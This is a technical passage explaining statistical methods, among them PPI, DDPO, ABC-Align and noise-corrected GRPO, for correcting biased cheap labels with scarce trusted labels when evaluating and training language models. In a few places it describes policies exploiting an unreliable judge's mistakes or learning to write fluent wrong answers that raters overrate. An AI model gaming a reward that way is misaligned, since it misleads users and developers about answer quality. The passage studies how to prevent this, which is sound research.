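If an audit checks upvoted and downvoted answers at different rates, the company can easily correct for this as long as it knows the probability with which it selected each answer. Suppose experts check 250 upvoted and 250 downvoted answers. The plain average of the errors is 5.5 points, which gives an estimate of 64.5 percent. Upvoted answers make up 70 percent of the pool but only half of the audit, so each should get a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each downvoted answer should get 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The weighted average error is 12.6 points, and the estimate returns to 57.4 percent. Unequal probabilities can be better than equal ones if the company chooses them well. But if the company has checked only downvoted answers, weights cannot correct the audit, and it must add a random sample of upvoted answers.

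Often nobody recorded the probabilities. Staff may have checked more medical answers than others, for instance, without following a rule. *Doubly robust estimation* gives the company two chances to get this right. Let x be everything recorded about an answer, such as its topic, length and vote. The company builds a model m(x) of the chance that the answer is correct and a model π(x) of the chance that staff audited it. It then averages the following quantity over all answers, audited or not:

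m(x) + (S/π(x)) · (Y − m(x)),

where S is 1 for audited answers and 0 for the rest. Each answer contributes a prediction, and the audited ones also contribute a correction, which counts for more if such answers rarely got an audit.

Suppose answers of a given kind are really correct with probability μ, and staff really audited them with probability π₀. The average error for this kind of answer is then

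(m − μ) · (1 − π₀/π).

The estimate's error is zero if either the prediction model or the audit-probability model is right. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply, so the estimate can still be close. For example, if a prediction is 10 points too high and an audit probability is 10 percent too high, the resulting error is 0.9 points.

PPI is the special case in which every answer has the same chance of an audit. *PPI++* shows that the standard doubly robust estimator for a mean then has the same form as the PPI++ estimator, with the weight fixed at 1/(1 + n/N), which would be 0.95 in the example. Song and colleagues point out that plain PPI loses the double protection because it assumes equal audit probabilities even when they differ. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines both prediction and weighting for datasets in which somebody chose which items to label.

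Neither model helps if the choice of which answers to audit depends on something nobody recorded. Suppose staff are good at spotting errors, so that among answers with the same vote, they are twice as likely to audit a wrong one as a correct one. In the audit, 62 percent of upvoted answers and 7 percent of downvoted ones would then be correct, instead of 77 and 12 percent. Weighting by vote would give an estimate of 45 percent, about 12 points too low. Song and colleagues demonstrated this problem using house prices predicted from satellite images. When the chance of having a recorded price depended on the price itself, every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that used only the recorded prices. They note that this problem usually can't be detected from the data. The company therefore has to rely on how it chose the answers, and the safest way to choose them is with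 a random number generator.

### Old audits and judges trained on the audit

Even a random audit can become unrepresentative when the mix of items changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for this by reweighting the trusted sample, provided the relation between items and labels stays the same. If users start asking more medical questions, for example, the company can give audited medical answers more weight.

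Reweighting does not help if users start to judge the same answers differently, as voters on Chatbot Arena did in the study by Chen and colleagues. Suppose users become stricter and the share of upvotes falls from 70 to 66 percent, while the answers stay as good as before. A company that still subtracts the old error of 13 points will report a drop in accuracy from 57 to 53 percent. It can avoid this by auditing a few new answers each month. Comparing the average error on new and old audits shows whether the users' standard has changed.

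If the company trains an AI judge on the 500 expert verdicts and uses the judge's scores as the proxy, the correction will be too small. The judge will do better on those 500 answers than on new ones because it was trained on those verdicts, so its measured error will be too low. In Song and colleagues' test on house prices, using the same data for both training and correction produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

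Setting some verdicts aside for training solves this but leaves fewer for the correction. *Cross-fitting* uses every verdict for both. The company splits the 500 answers into, say, five groups of 100 and trains five judges, each on four of the groups. It measures each judge's error only on the group that judge was not trained on, then averages the five results. Users' votes do not have this problem as long as users cannot see the experts' verdicts.

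### Experts who share the users' bias

Any bias in the experts' verdicts passes in full into the PPI estimate, however many votes the company has. Suppose 40 of the 290 answers that the experts passed are wrong, but written so fluently that users upvoted them and the experts missed the mistakes. Only 250 of the 500 audited answers are then correct. With perfect verdicts, PPI++ would have put accuracy at about 49.5 percent instead of 57.4. The shared mistakes also make the votes look more reliable than they are. Votes have a correlation of 0.59 with the expert verdicts but only 0.48 with the truth, so the company reports a smaller standard error than it would with perfect verdicts.

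Random slips by the experts matter too, because they do not cancel out in a yes-or-no average. If experts pass a correct answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability a, the share they pass is

s · θ + a · (1 − θ).

Experts who misjudge one answer in ten, whether or not it is correct, have s = 0.9 and a = 0.1. If 95 percent of a chatbot's answers are correct, these experts will pass only 86 percent. The gap is smaller when accuracy is near 50 percent, because the correct answers they reject and the incorrect answers they pass nearly cancel out. In the example, the recorded 57.4 percent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 59.3 percent.

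A company that knows s and a can undo this error:

θ = (share passed − a) / (s − a).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI judges. Developers who check a judge against imperfect human labels learn how often it agrees with the humans, not how often it is right. If they know the humans' error rates, they can calculate the judge's with matrix algebra. But this calculation assumes that, among items with the same true label, the judge's mistakes are independent of the humans', which is false when fluent errors deceive both.

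The error rates have to come from labels that are better than the experts' first verdicts. The company could pick 100 of the 500 audited answers at random and give them to a panel that has more time, has access to sources and hasn't seen the earlier verdicts or the votes. It could then correct the estimate further by the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the panel's. If the panel finds that the experts' pass rate was 8 points too high, the estimate falls from 57.4 to 49.4 percent. The standard error rises from 1.8 points to about 3, because only 100 answers support the new correction, but it is still smaller than the 5 points the company would get from the panel's 100 verdicts alone.

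This correction works only if the panel can recognise errors that the experts missed. If nobody can recognise a certain kind of error, PPI counts answers containing it as correct, and the reported confidence interval does not reflect the resulting bias.

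## Training a model on both kinds of label

A corrected average measures how good the company's chatbot is but doesn't improve it. To improve the chatbot, the company has to train on the labels, and the obvious approach is to combine the cheap labels and the trusted ones in one dataset.

### Why pooling leaves the bias in

In the earlier example, 80 percent of raters prefer a false but flattering answer to a true but dry one. Suppose experts who check the facts choose the flattering answer only 20 percent of the time, and the company has 10,000 user votes and 500 expert choices on such pairs. The flattering answer then wins (8,000 + 100)/10,500, or 77 percent, of the pooled comparisons. Its fitted Bradley–Terry lead is 1.22, compared with 1.39 from the votes alone and −1.39 from the expert choices alone.

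The company could count each expert choice several times. At 20 times, the two sources have equal influence and the result is a tie. Higher weights bring the result closer to the experts' view, but the votes then contribute almost nothing. No weight both removes the bias and keeps the information in the votes, because pooling makes no use of the pairs that have both a vote and an expert's choice, which are the only evidence of how far the votes are off.

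### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use such pairs to correct the training loss. Their method, debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO), minimises

A training loss that uses both kinds of label is the average DPO loss on the N proxy-labeled pairs minus the average of w · [loss with the proxy label − loss with the trusted label] on the n trusted pairs.

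The second average estimates how much the proxy labels distort the loss, just as PPI estimates how much they distort an average. In the example, votes favour the flattering answer on 80 percent of the trusted pairs, while experts favour it on 20 percent. Subtracting the 60-point difference from the votes' 80 percent gives the experts' 20 percent.

A little algebra shows what the correction does to each pair. Let m be the policy's margin, the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss, which is positive when the policy favours response 1. Let z be 1 if the label prefers response 1 and 0 otherwise. The DPO loss is then

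log(1 + e^m) − z · m.

Only the last term depends on the label, so trusted pairs on which the two labels agree drop out of the correction. If the rater chose response 1 and the expert chose response 2, the correction adds w · m to the loss, so training lowers m, towards the expert's choice. This pressure stays constant, whereas in ordinary DPO it fades once the policy has learned a preference. A large network could therefore in principle keep reducing the loss by memorising the few corrected pairs and pushing their margins further and further. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that rewards are bounded and that the policy has limited flexibility.

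The importance weight w applies to trusted pairs whose responses came from a different model, such as an older version of the chatbot. It equals the probability that the current model would write the two responses, divided by the probability that the other model would. These weights can become extreme because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. If the current model gives every token 1.01 times the probability that the other model does, a pair of 200-token responses gets a weight of 1.01^400, or about 54.

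Xia and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The part due to the trusted sample is proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of trusted pairs and ν is the share of pairs on which proxy and trusted labels disagree. If they disagree on one pair in ten, 500 trusted pairs make this part as small as 5,000 would without the factor of ν. The formula omits constants, so it shows how the error scales but doesn't predict its size.

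### DDPO on sentiment, summaries and dialogue

To test DDPO, Xia and colleagues randomly reversed 40 percent of the labels in sets of labeled pairs to imitate a bad AI judge, then restored the true labels on a fifth of the pairs. They trained a model of 125 million parameters to write positive film reviews and models of 1.5 billion parameters to summarise forum posts and answer single questions. In a further dialogue test, they used a small language model for the proxy labels and a larger one from the same family for the trusted labels. The two sets of labels matched on 62 percent of pairs.

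| Test | DPO on pooled labels | DDPO | DPO with every label trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as rater | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The figures are win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks. Where tests varied the randomness of the models' writing, the figures are for a low setting. DDPO closed 77 to 92 percent of the gap between training on pooled labels and training on fully trusted ones when the label errors were random reversals, but only 60 percent when the errors came from a real model.

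Random reversals are an easy case. If people prefer a response 90 percent of the time, reversing 40 percent of the labels at random lowers this to 58 percent, so the same response is still preferred, but less strongly. These errors are closer to noise than to rater bias because they don't favour any kind of answer. The right order could be recovered from enough of these labels without any trusted sample. The small model's mistakes are more realistic because they probably follow a pattern.

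Xia and colleagues did not compare DDPO with ordinary DPO trained only on the trusted fifth of the data. The results therefore show that correcting the proxy labels is better than pooling them with the trusted ones, but not how much the proxy labels added. The trusted pairs were also a random subset of the whole dataset, so all the weights w should equal 1, and the tests provide little evidence of how DDPO performs when the trusted and proxy-labelled responses come from different sources.

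### DIPO: estimating preferences directly

DDPO, like DPO, assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Its companion, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), avoids that assumption by maximising the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one from the starting model, minus the usual penalty for moving away from that model. At each training step, the policy and the starting model write new answers, and an AI judge compares them. The judge's average verdict is a direct but biased estimate of the policy's win rate. DIPO subtracts an estimate of this bias, which it calculates from the trusted pairs, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy and the starting model would be likely to write.

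This is a form of the doubly robust estimation described earlier. The judge's preferences serve as the prediction, and the weights come from the estimated probabilities of the responses. But the weights change as the policy changes, and DIPO has to cap them. The capped weights no longer remove all of the bias once the policy produces answers unlike any in the trusted sample.

DIPO's results were more modest. Compared with training on pooled labels, it raised the win rate from 79.9 to 87.4 percent on film reviews, from 66.2 to 71.7 on summaries and from 57.2 to 60.3 on dialogue. The same kind of training with only trusted labels reached 96.4, 85.3 and 64.8 percent. An existing offline method with no bias correction did better than DIPO in four of seven comparisons. DIPO+, a version that gives the trusted labels extra weight, beat that method in six of the seven. Language models supplied the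 "human" labels in all the DIPO tests, and the same models also judged the results for summaries and dialogue.

### Prediction-powered gradients

Training a network consists of many small steps. At each one, the developer takes a batch of examples and calculates the *gradient*, which shows how to change the model's parameters to lower the loss. A method from 2025 called PP-SSL corrects this gradient instead of the whole loss. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe PP-SSL and build on it. It calculates three gradients at each step:

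- g_h, from the trusted labels on n trusted items;
- g_p, from the proxy labels on the same n items;
- G_p, from the proxy labels on N other items.

It then changes the parameters according to

g_h + λ · (G_p − g_p).

This applies PPI++ to gradients instead of averages, so it is also unbiased for any fixed λ. PP-SSL adjusts λ during training to reduce the noise.

As with PPI++, more proxy labels eventually stop helping. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient from a single trusted label, σ_f² the variance of the gradient from a single proxy label, and C the covariance of the two on the same item. Frankel and colleagues show that the variance of the unbiased estimate cannot fall below S/n, where

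S = σ² − C²/σ_f².

S is the variation in trusted gradients that the proxy gradients cannot predict. With few trusted labels, S/n is large no matter how many proxy labels the developer has.

### ABC-Align: accepting some bias

Frankel and colleagues get below this limit by giving up on an unbiased estimate. Their method, ABC-Align, uses

a · g_h + b · G_p + (1 − a − b) · g_p.

Setting a = 1 gives PP-SSL, and setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives training on proxy labels alone. Let B be the difference between the average gradient under proxy labels and the average gradient under trusted labels. The estimate then has a bias of (1 − a) · B. With unlimited proxy labels and the best choice of b, its expected squared error is

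(1 − a)² · B² + a² · S/n,

where B² is the squared length of B. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A larger a reduces one and increases the other, and the sum is smallest at

a* = B² / (B² + S/n).

The error is then a* · S/n, which is always below the unbiased method's S/n when the proxy bias is finite. For B² = 0.01 and S = 1, the formula gives:

| Trusted labels, n | Best weight, a* | Error of proxy labels alone | Error of the best unbiased method | Error with a* |
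|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

Accepting some bias cuts the error to a third when there are 50 trusted labels, but the advantage almost disappears with 1,000 because the trusted labels are then precise enough on their own.

The developer does not know B² and has to estimate it from the same scarce trusted labels. Squaring the observed gap between g_p and g_h would count noise as bias. In one of their experiments, Frankel and colleagues instead split the trusted batch in two, calculated the gap in each half, and took the product of the two gaps. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, it cancels from the product on average. In the other experiments, a controller adjusted a and b after every step to reduce an estimate of the error.

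The formula treats bias and variance as equally harmful, which is doubtful over a long training run. They may do equal damage in any one step. Over thousands of steps with new batches, however, the noise partly cancels, while the bias pushes the model the same way every time. A developer who has 10,000 trusted labels but uses only 50 per step would accept a bias that the full set could have removed. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that the bias persists and propose a variant that gradually reduces it to zero.

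B is also an average over all items. If raters misjudge only answers about drug interactions, and these are 1 percent of the data, even a severe bias on them adds little to B. Following the formula then means relying mostly on the raters, even for drug interactions.

### ABC-Align with reward models and DPO

Frankel and colleagues first trained a reward model on a public set of 80,000 comparisons. They treated the dataset's own labels as trusted, kept 1, 5 or 10 percent of them, and reversed each of the others with a probability of 5, 10 or 20 percent. In the hardest case, with about 780 trusted labels and a 20 percent chance of reversal, ABC-Align predicted 77 percent of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 70 percent for PP-SSL and 64 percent for training on the trusted labels alone.

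Part of ABC-Align's lead over PP-SSL may be due to tuning. In one setting, ABC-Align's controller reached about 68 percent and PP-SSL reached about 64. When Frankel and colleagues tried a range of fixed weights for each method, the best results were about 69 and 67 percent. Allowing some bias therefore added about 2 points, and the rest of the difference came from PP-SSL's rule for choosing λ.

Further runs replaced the random reversals with labels from other reward models, which have consistent faults such as a bias toward certain styles. All of these runs had trusted labels for 5 percent of the data.

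| Source of proxy labels | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels alone | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The first three rows are better evidence than the random reversals that the method can handle structured errors. The last row is puzzling because an untrained model's labels contain no information about preferences and should not help, yet ABC-Align gained 5 points over the trusted labels alone. PP-SSL gained nothing from them. ABC-Align's mixing may have steadied the training regardless of the labels' content, or the difference may be partly chance. Either explanation would also account for some of the gain in the other rows.

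For DPO, the researchers trained all 3 billion parameters of a model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 comparisons, and randomly reversed 10 percent of the untrusted labels. With 5 percent of labels trusted, accuracy on held-out pairs was 72 percent for ABC-Align, 69 for PP-SSL, 67 for pooling and 64 for trusted labels alone. Training on trusted labels alone gave only 68 percent even when 30 percent of labels were trusted. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the policy's implied reward was higher for the preferred response, which does not show that the policy writes better answers. UltraFeedback's preferences come from ratings by GPT-4, so the labels that Frankel and colleagues describe as human came from an AI judge.

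### Correcting for known flip rates

Another way to use trusted labels is to measure how often the cheap reward is wrong, then adjust every reward accordingly. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, do this for rewards that are either 1 or 0, such as "correct" and "wrong". Let r be the true reward and r̃ the observed one. A wrong answer gets a 1 with probability ρ₊, and a correct answer gets a 0 with probability ρ₋. On average, then, a wrong answer receives ρ₊ and a correct one receives 1 − ρ₋. Applying the previous section's formula for undoing experts' errors to single answers gives the corrected reward

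r̂ = (r̃ − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

whose average equals r. For example, El Mansouri and colleagues estimated that a reward model for mathematics had ρ₊ = 0.02 and ρ₋ = 0.392. An observed 1 becomes 0.98/0.588, or 1.67, and an observed 0 becomes −0.03. A correct answer receives the first value 60.8 percent of the time and the second otherwise, which averages 1.

The correction amplifies noise when the observed reward is often wrong. With error rates of ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.5, the two corrected values are 6 and −4, although the true rewards are 1 and 0.

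Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models to reason, cancels this correction. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and GRPO turns their rewards into

(reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward for a group of answers from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers get a 1 and the others a 0, the results are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Correcting the rewards for errors by replacing 1 and 0 with 1.67 and −0.03 gives the same results. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either drop the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. In a test with artificial errors, a model trained with standard GRPO solved 75.7 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. The correction alone made almost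 no difference, at 75.4 percent, but adjusting the division as well raised the figure to 77.9 percent, close to the 78.4 percent reached with error-free rewards.

With Dr. GRPO and real reward models, the correction raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on the same mathematics problems. The largest gain, from 52.5 to 59.2 percent, was for a model with 1 billion parameters. On programming problems, where the reward model marked 53 percent of wrong solutions as correct, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

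These gains may come from strengthening the reward relative to the penalty for leaving the starting model, rather than from better rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of flip rates for all prompts. Subtracting the group mean removes ρ₊, so in Dr. GRPO the correction only multiplies every difference in reward by the same number, 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is 1.7 for the mathematics reward model. A developer could get the same effect by lowering the penalty, without knowing any flip rates. With some artificial errors, the corrected 1-billion-parameter model outperformed its counterpart trained on perfect rewards, by 71.0 to 65.7 percent. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but variation between training runs could also produce such a result.

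### Flip rates that vary

The correction assumes the flip rates are the same for all the answers it covers. Suppose a company uses average rates that add up to 0.5, but the true sum is 0.8 for medical questions and 0.2 for cooking. The uncorrected difference between correct and wrong answers is then 0.2 for medicine and 0.8 for cooking. The correction divides both by 0.5, which gives 0.4 and 1.6, when both should be 1. Training still favours correct answers in both topics, but four times as strongly for cooking.

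The direction of the reward can also reverse. Suppose raters pass 70 percent of wrong answers on some medical topic and only 50 percent of correct ones. Correcting with the average error rates would leave a reward that favours wrong answers on that topic. Rates measured separately for the topic would fix this, because the two error rates add up to 1.2, which makes the denominator negative and flips the sign of the reward.

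Rates that vary between answers to the same prompt are worse, because training works by comparing those answers. Suppose the average rates are ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.3. A fifth of the wrong answers are fluent and raters pass 80 percent of them, while they pass 5 percent of the clumsy ones. The average is still 0.2, but the corrected rewards come out as follows:

- a correct answer gets (0.7 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.0 on average;
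- a clumsy wrong answer gets (0.05 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.3;
- a fluent wrong answer gets (0.8 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.2.

The policy learns to write fluent wrong answers, even though the company measured the average rates perfectly.

Differences between raters can do similar damage. Suppose a lenient rater passes 90 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones, while a strict rater passes 50 percent and 10 percent. On average, they pass 30 percent of wrong answers and fail 30 percent of correct ones. If the company corrects both raters' labels with these averages, a wrong answer judged by the lenient rater gets an average reward of 0.5, the same as a correct answer judged by the strict one. This only adds noise if the company assigns answers to raters at random. But if raters choose what to judge, and lenient ones prefer long answers, the rewards will be biased towards length. Correcting each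 rater's labels with that rater's own error table would solve this, provided the company has enough gold questions to estimate the tables.

The estimated rates also depend on how they are measured. El Mansouri and colleagues altered correct answers to make them wrong, then counted how many the reward model approved. A policy's own mistakes may be more plausible than these altered answers, in which case the true ρ₊ is higher than the estimate.

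### Correctness checks together with a preference model

For mathematics and code, a program can supply trusted labels during training by checking an answer or running the code. Most other requests have no such check, so developers combine the two kinds of reward, for example by using checks where they exist and a reward model elsewhere. In their last experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on school mathematics. An automatic check scored the answers to between 5 and 30 percent of the prompts. A reward model scored the answers to all the prompts, and ABC-Align used the prompts with both scores to correct it. ABC-Align reached 72.1 percent accuracy with checks on 5 percent of prompts and 75.2 percent with checks on 30 percent. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind, and pooling was lower still.

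Frankel and colleagues standardised the check results and the reward model's scores separately before combining them. If the check gives 0 or 1 and the reward model gives anything from 0 to 10, the average of the raw scores would depend almost entirely on the reward model.

El Mansouri and colleagues instead use checks only to measure the reward model's flip rates, then train on the corrected reward model alone. They suggest that this could avoid the need to run every program a model writes during training, though they did not measure how much it would save.

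In both cases the reward model stands in for correctness. Often, though, a developer wants an answer to be both correct and pleasant to read, and then correcting the preference score towards the check is a mistake. The method would treat a liking for clear explanations as an error and subtract it. The developer needs a reward with two parts, such as

c + k · p,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is a preference score between 0 and 1, and k sets its importance. If k is 1.5, a wrong answer with p = 0.9 gets 1.35 and beats a correct one with p = 0.1, which gets 1.15. Keeping k below 1 guarantees that correct answers always score higher than wrong ones.

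This guarantee does not help when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong. Suppose k is 0.5 and all eight answers to a hard problem fail the check, with rewards between 0.40 and 0.45. GRPO divides by the small standard deviation, so these differences affect training as much as the difference between right and wrong would. The policy then learns to write the kind of wrong answer that people like best. The developer can avoid this by counting p only for correct answers. All eight rewards are then 0 and the group has no effect on training, so the model learns nothing from the hardest prompts. The check also needs to be reliable, because a correct answer that fails it gets no credit for its other qualities.

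### When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

The methods so far assume that the developer has some trusted labels. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies what happens without them. Developers usually train a model in two stages, first by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it imitates example answers, and then on comparisons between answers. Ye and colleagues made both stages unreliable by having a small model write the example answers and a classifier built on the same model choose between pairs of answers. They used the results to train a larger model on school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

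After fine-tuning on the small model's answers, the larger model outperformed the small one but remained well below what it could achieve with correct examples. Adding DPO then brought little or no improvement. On mathematics, DPO did help when a perfect judge made the comparisons, so unreliable comparisons were at least part of the reason it had helped so little.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to β, the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. A weak penalty gave the best results with a perfect judge, but with the unreliable judge it let the policy exploit the judge's mistakes and get worse. A strong penalty prevented this, but it also prevented the large changes the policy needed to unlearn the errors in its examples.

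Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses comparisons to improve the example answers instead of the policy:

1. Split the examples in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing example, and replace the example if the new answer wins.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the revised examples, and repeat.

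In the main experiments, they replaced at most 15 percent of the examples in each round, choosing those the judge was most confident about. Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. Replacing examples without the comparisons made the model worse.

Ye and colleagues also recruited online workers, who had one or two minutes to write an answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two. They collected 1,000 example answers and 1,000 comparisons per round for each method, trained a 70-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. With a weak penalty, DPO improved the model at first and then levelled off. With a strong penalty, it improved the model slowly. Refinement led to larger gains over the two rounds. These results resembled those of the simulations with poor examples but reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers could still tell good answers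 from bad ones in the time they had. The study is therefore weaker evidence about raters who cannot recognise a good answer. It also tested DPO but not RLHF with a separate reward model.

Refinement depends on the judge choosing the better answer more often than not. With the false but flattering answers from the start of this section, 80 percent of the votes would favor the false answer, and each round would add more false answers to the examples. A company with a few trusted labels could use them to check a random sample of the replacements in each round, and stop if fewer than half are improvements.

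### From simulated raters to real ones

None of the experiments that corrected proxy labels with trusted ones used people as the biased raters. The hurried workers were real people, but Ye and colleagues did not correct their judgements.

| Experiment | Source of trusted labels | Source of proxy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO, film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | Random reversals |
| DDPO, summaries and dialogue | People; a large language model in the further dialogue test | Random reversals; a small language model in the further dialogue test |
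| DIPO | Language models | Random reversals; another language model in a further test on summaries |
| ABC-Align, reward model | The dataset's own labels | Random reversals; other reward models |
| ABC-Align, DPO | GPT-4's ratings | Random reversals |
| ABC-Align, GRPO | Automatic checks | A reward model |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | Automatic checks | Random reversals; reward models |
| Label refinement | None | Small language models; hurried workers |

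DDPO, PP-SSL and ABC-Align all need a proxy label on every trusted item, which is a problem when the proxy labels come from a human pool. A developer can run an AI judge on the trusted items at any time but cannot make users vote on them. Restricting the trusted sample to items with votes would bring back the selection bias discussed earlier. A better solution is to train a reward model on the votes and use its predictions as the proxy labels, since it can score any answer. The correction then covers the reward model's errors as well as the raters' bias, provided the developer does not train the reward model on the trusted items.

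The trusted items must also match the prompts the policy trains on. DDPO's weights adjust for differences in the responses to a given prompt but not for differences in the prompts. If the experts checked mostly mathematics and users mostly ask for personal advice, the developer also needs importance weights for topics. These help only if the trusted sample contains some personal advice.

Most importantly, there must be enough trusted labels for the model to learn which answers the raters overrate. A company estimating an average needs only the average error, but training a policy requires a correction that carries over from the trusted pairs to millions of others. This is easy when labels are reversed at random, because every kind of pair needs the same correction. Human biases are more specific. If raters are misled only by confident medical answers, and these make up 4 percent of the pairs,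 a random sample of 500 trusted pairs contains about 20 of them. The network might learn from these to give less credit to confident medical answers, to all medical answers, or to all confident answers, and 20 pairs may be too few to determine which correction is right.

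## Choosing which items to check against ground truth

A random sample contains few examples of any rare kind of answer. If a developer suspects that raters misjudge confident medical answers, for instance, the developer can check more of them for the same money by checking fewer of the answers that raters nearly always judge correctly. The developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling when calculating the result, and loses accuracy if the suspicion is wrong.

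### Dividing the budget between strata

Suppose an AI judge has scored all of a company's answers, and the company sorts them into groups called *strata*, such as topics. It checks a random sample in each stratum, corrects the judge's average there, and combines the strata according to their shares of traffic. If AI verdicts far outnumber checks, the variance of the result is about

sum over all strata of a² · σ² / n,

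where a is the stratum's share of traffic, σ is the standard deviation of the judge's error in it, and n is the number of checks. One more check in a stratum lowers the variance by about a²σ²/n². The company should shift checks between strata until this gain is the same everywhere, which happens when n is proportional to a · σ. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

For example, let routine questions make up 80 percent of traffic and medical questions 20 percent:

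| | Routine | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic, a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the judge's error, σ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| a · σ | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Checks in proportion to traffic | 400 | 100 |
| Checks under Neyman allocation | 308 | 192 |

If the judge's mistakes go equally often in both directions, these deviations mean that it is wrong on 4 percent of routine answers and 25 percent of medical ones. Neyman allocation gives a variance of 0.26²/500, which is 18 percent lower than the 0.082/500 from proportional allocation. Proportional allocation would need 607 checks instead of 500 to reach the same variance.

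The formula depends on how much the error varies within a stratum, not on how large it is. If the judge scored every medical answer exactly 10 points too high, a few checks would be enough to measure and remove the error. In simulations from *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), correcting two strata separately helped when the judge's average error differed between them, and optimal allocation helped further when the spread of the errors differed.

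### Relying on the judge's confidence

The company does not know σ before it has checked anything, but it could estimate σ from the judge's confidence. A 95 percent chance that an answer is correct implies a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05), about 0.22, and a 50 percent chance implies 0.5. An overconfident judge would make these estimates too low. If the company believed that σ was 0.05 for routine questions when it was really 0.2, it would make only 143 routine checks, and the variance would be 26 percent higher than with proportional allocation.

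Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how often this happens. They used three sets of human preferences between AI answers, and human verdicts on whether the sources cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. They hid the human labels, revealed only those that a method selected, usually a quarter of them, and compared the resulting estimate with the average of all the labels. Their baseline sorts items into ten bins by AI score, checks the same fraction of each bin, and averages the human labels, weighting each bin by its size.

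Binning items by their AI scores already achieves most of what is possible. Without bins, the squared error was 7 to 62 percent higher on the preference data and nearly three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. Adding the best possible linear correction with the AI scores, of the kind PPI++ makes, would have reduced the squared error by only a further 1 to 5 percent. Items in the same narrow bin have nearly the same score, so the scores can explain little of the variation within a bin.

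Allocating checks by the judge's confidence had much larger effects. It lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5 percent, but raised it for the others, by as much as 71.7 percent. For the system that gained most, the human labels in the five lowest bins did not vary, so checks there were wasted. For the system that lost most, the rule cut the top bin's checks from 25 to 5 because the judge was almost certain about the answers in it, but people accepted only 77 percent of those answers.

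Making the judge's probabilities less extreme, for instance by changing 80 percent to 67, reduced the squared error in 20 of 27 tests, while making them more extreme increased it in 26. A company should therefore lower an AI judge's confidence before using it.

### Learning from a pilot

The company could instead use part of its budget for a pilot and estimate σ from the results. Pilots have to be small, so their estimates are rough, and reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate can bias it. Suppose 90 percent of the answers in a bin are correct and the pilot checks five. If all five are correct, the bin looks uniform and the company adds only 2 checks. Otherwise it adds 20. The pilot therefore supplies five of the bin's 7 checks when it finds no errors, but only five of 25 when it finds any, so the bin's estimated accuracy averages 93 percent instead of 90.

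Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the budget as a pilot. When they pooled all the labels in each bin, allocation learned from the pilot did worse than allocation based on the judge's confidence for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations did better than confidence alone for 17 systems, typically by about 7 percent. However, the averaged allocation's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time, and on the preference data it helped in only one of eight cases. When they combined the labels in two other ways that avoid the bias, the learned allocation beat the ten-bin baseline for at most one system.

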